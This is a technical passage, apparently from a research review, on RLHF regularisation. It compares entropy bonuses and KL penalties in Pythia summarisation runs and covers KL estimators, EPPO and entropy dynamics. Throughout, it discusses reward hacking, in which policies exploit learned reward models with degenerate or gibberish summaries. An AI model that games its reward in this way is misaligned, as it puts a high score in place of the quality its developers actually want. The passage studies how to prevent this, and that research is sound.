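|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Entropy, 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Entropy, 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| KL, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For a 53-token summary, the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, gives each nat a weight of about 0.009 points, less than a fifth of its weight under the KL penalty. The smallest coefficient gives it about 1/265 of the KL penalty's weight. With a coefficient of 0.5, the two weights would be equal only for a ten-token summary. For them to be equal at 53 tokens, the coefficient would have to be 2.65.

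Suppose again that one 53-token summary is half a nat per token more surprising than another. The strongest entropy bonus gives the more surprising summary 0.25 points more reward. If a summary is half a nat per token more probable under the policy than under the reference policy, the KL penalty subtracts 1.3 points from its reward. The reward model's scores typically have a spread of 1.4 to 1.9 points, so the KL penalty can change which summaries training reinforces, but the entropy bonus rarely will.

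According to the closed-form solution, even with the strongest bonus in the study, a fully trained policy would concentrate on the responses that the reward model scores highest. A response scored 0.1 points higher than another would be about 40,000 times as likely.

A weak bonus would also explain why the run with a coefficient of zero did almost as well as the others. The study shows that bonuses in this range barely matter, but not whether stronger ones would help.

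The mismatch also affects the argument about cause. The expansion of the KL penalty showed that a penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ contains an entropy bonus worth 0.05 points per nat. For a summary of 53 tokens, that bonus is more than five times as strong as the one in any of the "maximum entropy" runs. The KL runs were still stable, so an entropy bonus does not cause overoptimisation by itself, at least when the reward also includes the reference policy's log-probability.

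Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus thus removed the preference for text that is likely under the reference policy, and also cut the weight on entropy by a factor of five or more. The first change is probably the one that mattered, since the worked example and the robustness bounds both depend on it, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

Dropping the division by length would not make the test fair. At 0.05 points per nat, a policy that averages one nat of surprise per token could gain about one point by lengthening a 32-token summary to 53 tokens. The KL penalty has less of this problem because each extra token lowers both the policy's log-probability and the reference policy's, and the two changes largely cancel. Keeping the division and raising the coefficient to about 2.65 would be a fairer comparison.

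### Would a stronger bonus have worked?

The best reply to this criticism is that a stronger bonus would have failed in another way, by pulling the policy towards random text. The study did not test coefficients above 0.5, but a rough calculation supports this reply.

Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, compared with 150,000 in the earlier examples, so uniformly random text has an entropy of $\log 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats per token. We assume about 1 nat per token for ordinary prose. For the proxy reward, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues report that their 1B reward models gave the validation summaries an average score of 2.1 and a maximum of about 8.3.

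The recipe gives a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacks the special token marking the end of a text, because the reward model has only learned to score finished summaries. A string of 53 random tokens includes that token about once in a thousand tries, so nearly all random text would score −1 if the entropy runs kept this rule. The next table adds the entropy bonus to each score.

| Entropy coefficient | Average summary | Top-scoring text | Random text |
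|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 8.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| 2.65 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 27.7 |

At 0.5, the largest entropy coefficient tested, text at the top of the reward model's range still has the highest total of reward and entropy bonus, so if that text is a hack, the bonus doesn't give the policy an incentive to abandon it. Random text has the higher total once the coefficient passes about 0.95. At 2.65, where the bonus has the same weight per nat as the KL penalty, random text's total is 17 points higher.

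As in the worked example, an average good summary never ranks first, because a hack with the same entropy always has a larger total.

The exact threshold is uncertain. Optimisation can find hacks that score above anything in the validation data, which would raise the threshold. Çağatan and Akgün rescaled rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, which would probably lower it, since the unscaled scores have a standard deviation above 1. The calculation also compares finished policies, while a real run begins with coherent text and might never reach random strings.

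Experiments on reasoning models show that an entropy bonus can make the policy collapse. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested four entropy coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.01. In all four runs, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. Entropy rose faster with larger coefficients. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) describes a bonus that turned the policy into a uniform distribution over tokens, where entropy is at its maximum.

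The right coefficient also depends on the data, so one that is safe for one set of prompts may not suit another. In *Magistral* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model lost entropy despite the bonus when trained on mathematics, but its entropy exploded with the same coefficient when it was trained on a mixture of mathematics and code. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* found that with a coefficient of 0.001, entropy declined steadily on one dataset and rose throughout training on another.

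These are indirect analogies for summarisation. Such coefficients usually apply to a separate entropy term in the loss, so their values are not comparable with those in the shaped reward. The models also write thousands of tokens per answer, far more than a 53-token summary, and *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* says that entropy bonuses behave well on short texts.

Ziegler and colleagues' small test is a closer comparison, because it used short texts and a learned reward. The gibberish it produced was far from uniformly random, so a fairly strong bonus can leave the hack in place without yet making the text random. Together with the calculation, this makes it unlikely that a much better coefficient lies just above 0.5. A few runs with coefficients between 0.5 and 3 would settle the question for this task.

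### One seed, one task

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration once, which is risky because results on this task can differ greatly between random seeds. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained each model size with four seeds and the same KL coefficient, 0.05, and two of the four 1B runs overoptimised. The KL divergences of those two runs reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the hacked summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces between the words.

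At 0.05 points per nat, the penalties for those policies were about 2.5 and 4.25 points. Even after subtracting the penalties, the two runs had a higher total reward than the others, so they did better on the objective being optimised.

A researcher who trained only one of those four models would have been equally likely to conclude that the KL penalty works or that it fails. Gentler training may partly explain why the penalty didn't fail in Çağatan and Akgün's study. They used a third of the reproduction's learning rate and made about one pass through the data, compared with eight and a half in the reproduction. They also used RLOO, whereas the reproduction used PPO with a critic.

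The 2.8B result is the strangest in the study because problems usually grow or shrink steadily with model size, but here the middle model failed while the smaller and larger ones were stable at $10^{-7}$. The reproduction suggests that the 2.8B model should have been safer than the 1B model. In the reproduction, the 1B policies overoptimised, and the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% for the 2.8B reward models and 77% for the 6.9B ones.

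Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that single-seed runs cannot fully separate the pattern from variation between runs. Unlucky sampling in individual runs is an unlikely cause. If each of the twelve runs (six coefficients at two learning rates) had an independent 50% chance of failing, all twelve would fail about once in 4,000 repeats of the experiment. But the runs are probably not independent. If they all used the same supervised model and the same reward model, one easily exploited flaw in the reward model could have made all twelve fail. The KL run would have used the same flawed reward model without failing, which would still be evidence for the penalty. Retraining the 2.8B reward model with a few different seeds would show whether the failure is due to that model size or to one faulty reward model.

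Part of the 1B model's rise in win rate from 30–35% to 50–55% could come from longer summaries, if GPT-4o-mini prefers them as GPT-3.5 does. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that preference in GPT-3.5, and also found that policies trained with PPO wrote longer summaries than the supervised models did. Their policies still won at similar summary lengths, so the improvement was real, but a raw win rate overstates it. A preference for length matters less for comparing a bonus with no bonus, unless the bonus changed how long the summaries were.

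All the results also come from one task with very short outputs. Çağatan and Akgün chose it because they could measure overoptimisation consistently against fixed human summaries. They tried to extend the study to Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply, but could not reproduce the published baselines for DPO. With a second implementation, DPO failed to beat the supervised model and its results varied greatly from run to run, so they dropped the dataset. This failure is not evidence about entropy bonuses, because it arose with a different method. But it leaves the study without results on how an entropy bonus behaves in open-ended conversation, where replies are longer and the reward model has more ways to be wrong.

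## How does the distance from the starting model grow under each regime?

Çağatan and Akgün tracked two KL divergences in their Pythia runs. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how far the policy at step $t$ is from the reference policy, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})$ measures how much the latest update changed it.

Many small updates can add up to a large distance from the starting model. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the model's parameters. If 100 updates of 0.001 nats each push the parameters in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting model is about $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ nats. If their directions are unrelated, the changes partly cancel and it is only about 0.1 nats.

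### The curves in the Pythia runs

Çağatan and Akgün found that, with a well-tuned KL penalty, the distance from the reference policy grew early in training and then rose slowly. An otherwise identical run with a weaker penalty overoptimised. They also report that small changes in the coefficient can cause large shifts in KL divergence, and that each model needs its own coefficient even when the dataset is the same.

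With an entropy bonus, the distance grew roughly linearly in the 1B and 6.9B models, without immediate collapse. The 2.8B model's summaries collapsed even though it ended at almost the same KL divergence as the 1B model, so the same distance was not safe for both models. The entropy objective does not make a policy settle at a particular distance from the reference, so the learning rate and the number of updates largely determine where a short run ends.

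The divergence between consecutive updates stayed bounded under the KL penalty, even in runs that overoptimised because the penalty was too weak. Under the entropy bonus, it kept increasing despite much lower learning rates, including in runs that looked healthy early on.

This increase is surprising because the learning rate declined linearly over each run, and halving the size of a parameter change should cut the resulting KL divergence to about a quarter. The divergence per update rose anyway, so either successive gradients must have become more consistent, or the same parameter change must have altered the output more.

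However, the divergence between consecutive updates is a poor warning sign of reward hacking, though it is a better indicator of which regulariser a run used. It stayed low in some runs that overoptimised and rose in some that did not.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the objective causes the instability. Their comparison supports this in one sense, since removing the KL penalty changed the curves. But they compared entropy runs with KL-penalised runs, so their results can't separate the effect of adding the bonus from the effect of removing the penalty. The bonus was so weak that removing the penalty is the more likely cause. Plotting the same two quantities for an unregularised run would help settle this.

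### Why tighter clipping did not help

PPO's clipping is meant to limit large updates, but tightening it did not stop the updates from growing or the policy from overoptimising. For the 2.8B model, Çağatan and Akgün reduced the clipping range from its usual 0.2 to 0.0001, so clipping acted after a good token's probability had risen by only 0.01%.

One likely reason is that clipping never affects the first step on a batch, when the probability ratio is exactly 1. The code makes four passes over each batch, and a very narrow clipping range mostly blocks the later steps. AdamW's step size also depends little on the size of the gradient, so removing much of the gradient may not make the step much smaller.

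### What each term charges for a response

The difference between the regularisers is easiest to see in individual responses. Suppose the policy writes two 40-token responses, each with a log-probability of −40. The reference policy gives the first a log-probability of −60 and the second −200, or about one in 150 per token on average. The table shows what each regulariser adds to the reward with a coefficient of 0.05.

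| | Ordinary response | Odd response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the reference | −60 | −200 |
| KL penalty: part from $-\log\pi$ | +2 | +2 |
| KL penalty: part from $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | −3 | −10 |
| KL penalty: total | −1 | −8 |
| Entropy bonus, divided by length | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Entropy bonus, not divided by length | +2 | +2 |

The KL penalty lowers the odd response's score by seven points more than the ordinary one's. If the reward model overrates the odd response by less than seven points, the ordinary one still scores higher. The entropy bonus is the same for both responses, with or without length normalisation.

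### Is the KL penalty a restoring force?

Çağatan and Akgün explain the curves by saying that the KL term grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back. The entropy term instead raises the effective reward whenever $\pi(y \mid x)$ shrinks, so it provides "no analogous restoring force".

Like the entropy bonus, the KL penalty contains $-\log\pi$, so both raise the shaped reward of a response as its probability shrinks. If a response becomes ten times more probable, the KL penalty lowers its shaped reward by $2.3\beta$, and an entropy bonus without length normalisation lowers it by $2.3\alpha$. Both terms therefore resist concentration on one response, and do so equally strongly when their coefficients are equal.

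The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, while the entropy bonus pulls it towards uniformly random text. Suppose that, before training has changed the policy, a 40-token piece of gibberish has a log-probability of −200 under both the policy and the reference. The KL penalty doesn't change its reward. A length-normalised entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.05 adds 0.25 points to it, but only 0.05 to the reward of an ordinary 40-token response with a log-probability of −40.

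The KL penalty also explains the shape of its curve. Near the reference policy, proxy reward rises in proportion to the change in the policy, but KL divergence rises with the square of the change. The first steps therefore add almost no penalty, and each further step adds more than the last. A fully trained policy settles where one more nat of KL divergence would add exactly $\beta$ points of proxy reward.

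The KL penalty is less able to restore a policy that has already collapsed. Under RLOO, only differences between the penalties of responses to the same prompt matter. If all four sampled responses are hacks with a penalty of 8 points, the penalties cancel. If one is an ordinary response with a penalty of 1, the penalties raise its advantage by 7 points and lower each of the others by 2.3. This can't happen if the policy never produces the ordinary response, so the penalty has to act while some ordinary responses remain in the samples.

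Çağatan and Akgün's entropy penalty, which reversed the sign of the bonus, partly fits this account. At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so penalising text that is improbable under the policy also penalises text that is improbable under the reference. In the 1B run with a coefficient of 0.05, the KL divergence from the reference stayed bounded throughout. But the penalty depends on the current policy, so once the policy has learned a hack, the hack is no longer improbable and the penalty on it disappears.

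### Why the right coefficient differs between models

The coefficient converts nats into points of reward, so its effect depends on the reward model's scale. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, it needs twice the coefficient to produce the same trained policy. Çağatan and Akgün normalised their rewards, which reduces this problem but leaves at least two others.

The KL penalty depends partly on the reference policy, as in the earlier worked example. If another model's reference policy gave the odd response a log-probability of −100 instead of −200, the same coefficient would produce a penalty of 3 points instead of 8.

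The other is the accuracy of the reward model. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound on how much the average proxy reward can differ from the average true reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{average error} \le C\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}.$$

Here $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on $D_{\text{train}}$, the distribution of prompts and responses it was trained on. $D_\pi$ is the distribution the current policy produces. The $\chi^2$ divergence, like KL, measures how far apart two distributions are, but it gives more weight to large probability ratios. $C^2$ is the ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability in the training data, averaged over the policy's output.

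Suppose that $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.1 and that an exploit makes up 0.1% of the training responses. If the policy uses the exploit 1% of the time and keeps all other responses in their old proportions, the bound is 0.10. At 10% it rises to 0.33. At 50% it is 1.6, which is larger than the whole reward scale, so the bound is uninformative. If the reward model's $\sqrt{L}$ were half as large, each bound would halve and the policy could safely move further.

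The bound identifies factors that matter, but it can't be used to set a KL budget. $C$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence between the same two distributions. At 10 nats, $C$ is at least 148, so the bound is informative only if the reward model's typical error is below 0.007. It also doesn't explain why the 2.8B model in particular collapsed, since the 1B reward models were the least accurate in the open reproduction of the summarisation work.

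### Estimating the penalty from samples

The strength of the anchor also depends on how the code estimates the KL divergence from samples. Three estimators are common. They come from an informal note by John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w.$$

$k_1$ is the log-ratio in the definition of KL divergence. $k_3$ adds $w - 1$, which averages to zero over the policy's responses, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the KL divergence. The values below are for the policy from the first section, which writes A and B equally often, while the reference writes A 90% of the time and B 10%.

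| Response | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average (true KL: 0.51) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

For measuring the distance, $k_3$ looks like the best estimator because it is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that this advantage can disappear when the two policies are far apart. They also argue that measurement accuracy is the wrong test for a penalty. Training follows the penalty's gradient, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient.

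### Reward or loss

Changing the policy affects the KL divergence in two ways, because it changes both which responses appear and the log-ratio of each one. For an estimator $k$ with the right average, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Differentiating the estimator in the loss gives only the first part of the KL gradient, while subtracting it from the reward gives only the second. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) work out the consequences of putting the estimator in the loss.

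Differentiating $k_1$ gives $\nabla\log\pi$, which always averages to zero over samples from the policy. Using $k_1$ in the reward omits this term, so the gradient is still correct. Using it in the loss keeps only this term, which adds random noise and no KL penalty, whatever the coefficient. The estimator $k_2$ is biased, but it happens to give the correct gradient in the loss.

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. The next table shows how strongly four versions of the KL penalty push down the probability of a response, depending on how much more probable the response has become than it was under the reference model. A negative number means the penalty pushes the probability up.

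| $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $k_1$ in reward or $k_2$ in loss | $k_3$ in loss | $k_1$ in loss | $k_3$ in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9.0 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 5.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the correct version "a linear restoring force in log-probability". With $k_3$ in the loss, the downward push never exceeds 1, so a response that has become 1,000 times more probable is pushed down hardly more than one that has become ten times more probable. With $k_3$ in the reward, a response that has become less probable is pushed down further, because $k_3$ is positive whether the response is more or less probable than under the reference.

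Tang and Munos show that $k_3$ in the loss actually minimises the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference policy's responses. The best policy then has a different formula,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Applying it to the earlier worked example, with its good responses, rare hacks and nonsense, gives a very different result from the usual penalty.

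| $\beta$ | Share of hacks, usual KL penalty | Share of hacks, reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% | 52.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.03% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 90.5% |

The reversed penalty has a similar weakness to the entropy bonus. It grows when the policy gives less probability to the reference policy's usual responses, but it doesn't depend on which responses replace them. Moving half of the probability to hacks adds a penalty of about $0.7\beta$ points, whether the reference writes those hacks once in a thousand responses or once in a billion.

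The calculation treats a whole response as one action. GRPO is less affected because it applies $k_3$ to every token. If the log-ratio is the same at every token in the 40-token example, the total push against the odd response is 2.5 times the push against the ordinary one, compared with eight times under the correct penalty.

Even with $k_2$, losses applied to separate tokens also ignore how a token changes the KL divergence of later tokens. If an ordinary word leads into a passage that the reference policy is very unlikely to write, the loss penalises only the passage, whereas a KL penalty in the reward also penalises the word that led to it.

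### How much the implementation matters in practice

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that, when the policy stayed close to the reference, the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar curves of reward against KL divergence. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy reached the same reward only at a higher KL divergence, as expected of a term with no regularising effect.

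The difference was large when the policies were far apart. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, while using $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only a little. Accounting for later tokens reduced it faster still. Overoptimisation usually happens at larger distances, so the second experiment is more relevant to reward hacking, although it involved no reward model.

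*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics using RLOO, with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Version | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
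| $k_3$ in loss | Wrong | Stable |

Both stable versions learned the task, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better final models. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative gain in accuracy over the other version for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on science tests unlike the training data. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Adding $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

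A program checked the answers in these experiments, so the policies had no learned reward model to exploit. The results are good evidence that a badly implemented KL term can destabilise training, but they do not measure protection against reward hacking. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, as one would expect when the reward is correct and staying near the reference has little benefit.

A KL penalty was more useful when responses came from an older copy of the policy, which large systems often use to save time. Shah and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3-4B on the Countdown number puzzle, using copies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a KL term, and also with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward. Putting $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised it, with a coefficient of only 0.005.

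Old samples also bias the gradient, and several papers propose corrections. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio between the policy's current probability and its probability at sampling time. When the two are equal, the ratio is 1, so the value is unchanged, but differentiating the product supplies the missing half of the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, which makes the gradient correct for fresh samples but not for old ones. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each form of the penalty needs when the samples are old.

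### Clipping the log-ratio

According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), the AlpacaFarm implementation of RLHF also replaces negative values of $k_1$ with zero. This reduces noise but biases the estimate upward, and in the two-response example it would raise the average from 0.51 to 0.80. It also removes the reward for restoring text that has become too rare.

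Tang, Chen and He analyse a two-sided limit that keeps each response's log-ratio between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The penalty can then vary by at most $2\beta\tau$, so a smaller $\tau$ reduces sampling noise. But the clipped penalty differs from the intended one, and collecting more samples does not remove the difference.

Clipping the log-ratio can weaken the KL penalty most on responses far from the starting model, where the penalty matters most. Of the two 40-token responses, the ordinary one had a log-ratio of 20 nats and a penalty of 1 point, and the odd one had a log-ratio of 160 nats and a penalty of 8 points. With $\tau = 20$, both penalties would be 1 point, and the KL penalty would distinguish between them no better than an entropy bonus does.

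Çağatan and Akgün subtracted $k_1$ from the reward in their KL runs. This gives the correct gradient on fresh samples, so they compared the entropy bonus with a sound version of the KL penalty. A run with $k_3$ in the loss might have performed worse, and one with $k_1$ in the loss would have had effectively no regularisation.

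## Does entropy rise or fall when models hack their reward in other experiments?

In the Pythia runs, entropy fell when training was stable and rose when the policy overoptimised. In other experiments, entropy does not move in a consistent direction. Some hacked policies repeat a narrow template, which lowers entropy, while others drift into strange text, which can raise it. Few studies have measured entropy while a policy exploited a learned reward model. Most detailed measurements come from mathematics and coding, where a program checks the answers, so they are better evidence about exploration than about reward hacking.

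A method that its inventors describe as a form of entropy regularisation reduced reward hacking in several models, which seems to contradict Çağatan and Akgün.

### Energy loss and EPPO

The method comes from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. A language model produces each token by passing a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, through a stack of layers. Miao and colleagues define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. The energy loss of a layer is the energy that goes in minus the energy that comes out, averaged over the tokens of the response:

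$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1.$$

During ordinary PPO training, the energy loss in the final layer rose steadily in all four models tested. It rose most on responses that GPT-4 classed as hacks, meaning they went off topic, refused a harmless request or repeated one idea. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4's classification on 97.5% of 200 dialogue responses.

Their algorithm, energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO), subtracts a penalty when the energy loss differs from that of the supervised model on the same prompt:

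$$r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E_{\pi}(x)\big|.$$

The team tested EPPO on general dialogue and Reddit summarisation, using GPT-4 to judge its responses against those of PPO with a KL penalty. The table gives EPPO's wins and losses, and the rest are ties. The first two columns cover test sets from the same source as the dialogue training data, while AlpacaFarm contains unfamiliar instructions.

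| Policy | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59% to 11% | 46% to 21% | 51% to 20% | 57% to 18% |
| Llama2-7B | 49% to 22% | 56% to 21% | 41% to 26% | 55% to 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% to 26% | 36% to 34% | 41% to 21% | 49% to 21% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59% to 12% | 46% to 23% | 47% to 17% | 51% to 15% |

EPPO won all sixteen comparisons, although the Mistral result on Anthropic-Harmless was close to a draw. Human raters gave similar results for Llama3-8B, with 49% wins and 19% losses on AlpacaFarm and 51% wins and 20% losses on summaries. The result did not depend on a poorly chosen KL coefficient, since Miao and colleagues tried five between 0.0001 and 0.5 and EPPO beat all of them on both tasks.

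When the researchers tracked quality during training, unregularised PPO deteriorated badly in the later stages but PPO with a KL penalty did not, so these win rates don't show that the KL penalty failed to prevent hacking. PPO with the penalty improved less than EPPO, which the researchers attribute to the penalty restricting the policy too much. EPPO's advantage over the KL penalty is therefore mostly higher quality, with similar protection against hacking.

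### Is EPPO a form of entropy regularisation?

Miao and colleagues call EPPO "conceptually" entropy-regularised because, they argue, it stops the entropy of the model's output from dropping too far. The argument rests on this inequality:

$$H(Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + c)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}.$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, $\sigma$ is a positive constant, and $c$ is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. While the energy loss is below $-c$, increasing it lowers the right-hand side. The researchers conclude that limiting energy loss keeps entropy up.

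But the inequality only gives an upper bound on entropy. Entropy can still fall when that bound rises, so even a correct bound of this kind could not show that EPPO keeps output varied.

The bound also doesn't depend on the average energy loss. By definition, $-c$ is that average, so the expected square is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised the energy loss by the same amount on every prompt, the bound wouldn't change, even though EPPO is designed to suppress this rise.

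The most serious problem is that $H(Y)$ is a different entropy from the one an entropy bonus rewards. An entropy bonus rewards the policy entropy $H(\pi)$ from the earlier sections, which equals $H(Y \mid X)$ when averaged over prompts. The proof assumes that the prompt $X$ fully determines the response, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0$ and $H(Y)$ measures only how responses vary across prompts. For example, a model that gives every question its own fixed answer has a high $H(Y)$ but zero policy entropy.

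The distinction matters because Miao and colleagues treat hacking largely as a loss of relevance to the prompt. They measure relevance by mutual information, which is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

An entropy bonus raises the subtracted term, so it makes responses less relevant by this measure unless variety across prompts grows by at least as much.

EPPO also penalises departure from the supervised model, which a plain entropy bonus does not. The penalty is zero for the supervised model and grows as the final layer's behaviour changes, so random text isn't rewarded for being random. This constraint is looser than a KL penalty because it compares only one number per prompt, which many different policies can match. It adds little computation, since the developer can compute and store the supervised model's energy losses in advance.

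Miao and colleagues compared EPPO with a KL penalty, a length penalty and six ways of improving the reward model. Their results are good evidence that an anchor inside the network can replace one on output probabilities. They didn't test an entropy bonus, so their results neither support nor contradict Çağatan and Akgün's result about entropy bonuses.

### Entropy usually falls when the reward is correct

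Much better measurements of entropy come from studies of reasoning models. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding. They chose tasks with checkable answers "to avoid reward hacking", and by default used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

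Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A simple curve described the relationship between accuracy $R$ and the average entropy per token $H$:

$$R = b - a\,e^{H}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Accuracy can't rise above $b - a$, the formula's value at zero entropy. When entropy falls by a small amount $\delta$, accuracy rises by about $a\,e^{H}\delta$, so the same drop adds less accuracy when entropy is already low. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

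Cui and colleagues caution that the law is not universal, because other work found different patterns with different models or with data from other policies. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same fall in entropy during training. Models whose entropy fell further were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

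Entropy fell in the reasoning experiments, as it did in the stable Pythia runs. Falling entropy is therefore a normal part of successful training and isn't enough by itself to show reward hacking.

### Why entropy can move either way

Cui and colleagues also derive what decides the direction. For a small step of size $\eta$ with an idealised form of policy gradient, the change in entropy is approximately

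$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If the responses that training rewards are already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If training rewards rare responses, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

The two summaries from the first section illustrate the effect. A policy that writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Training that raises A to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.199 nats, while training that raises B to 15% increases it to 0.423 nats.

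In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because a capable model's most probable answers tend to be right. It was smaller on harder questions, where confidence was less closely linked to correctness. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains in the same way why entropy can rise as well as fall, and asks whether entropy has any causal effect on performance.

The formula does not depend on whether the reward is correct. Training against a reward model that overrates common phrases will lower entropy, while training against one that overrates unusual text will raise it, at least at first. Entropy rose in the failed Pythia runs, as one would expect if the reward model favoured text that the policy had rarely written.

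### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties on reasoning tasks

Losing entropy is a problem on reasoning tasks because the policy stops trying new approaches. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful attempts narrows the policy, so it finds fewer new successes and training reinforces an even smaller set of behaviours. Cui and colleagues found the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, hard to tune.

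| Entropy coefficient | Effect in Cui and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | Little influence on entropy |
| 0.005 | Stable entropy, but no better accuracy than the other runs |
| 0.01 | Entropy exploded |

The range of useful entropy coefficients is narrow and differs between experiments. A coefficient of 0.005 stabilised these runs, but the same value made Jiang and colleagues' mathematics model produce nonsense. A KL penalty towards the reference policy also kept entropy steady, but it lowered accuracy, as stronger penalties did in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

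Cui and colleagues then targeted the tiny share of tokens that caused most of the fall in entropy. In one Qwen2.5-7B batch, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but it was 5.65 among the top 0.02%. One method, Clip-Cov, leaves some of these tokens out of the update. The other, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to these tokens, measured against the policy that generated the samples rather than the original reference. With KL-Cov, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

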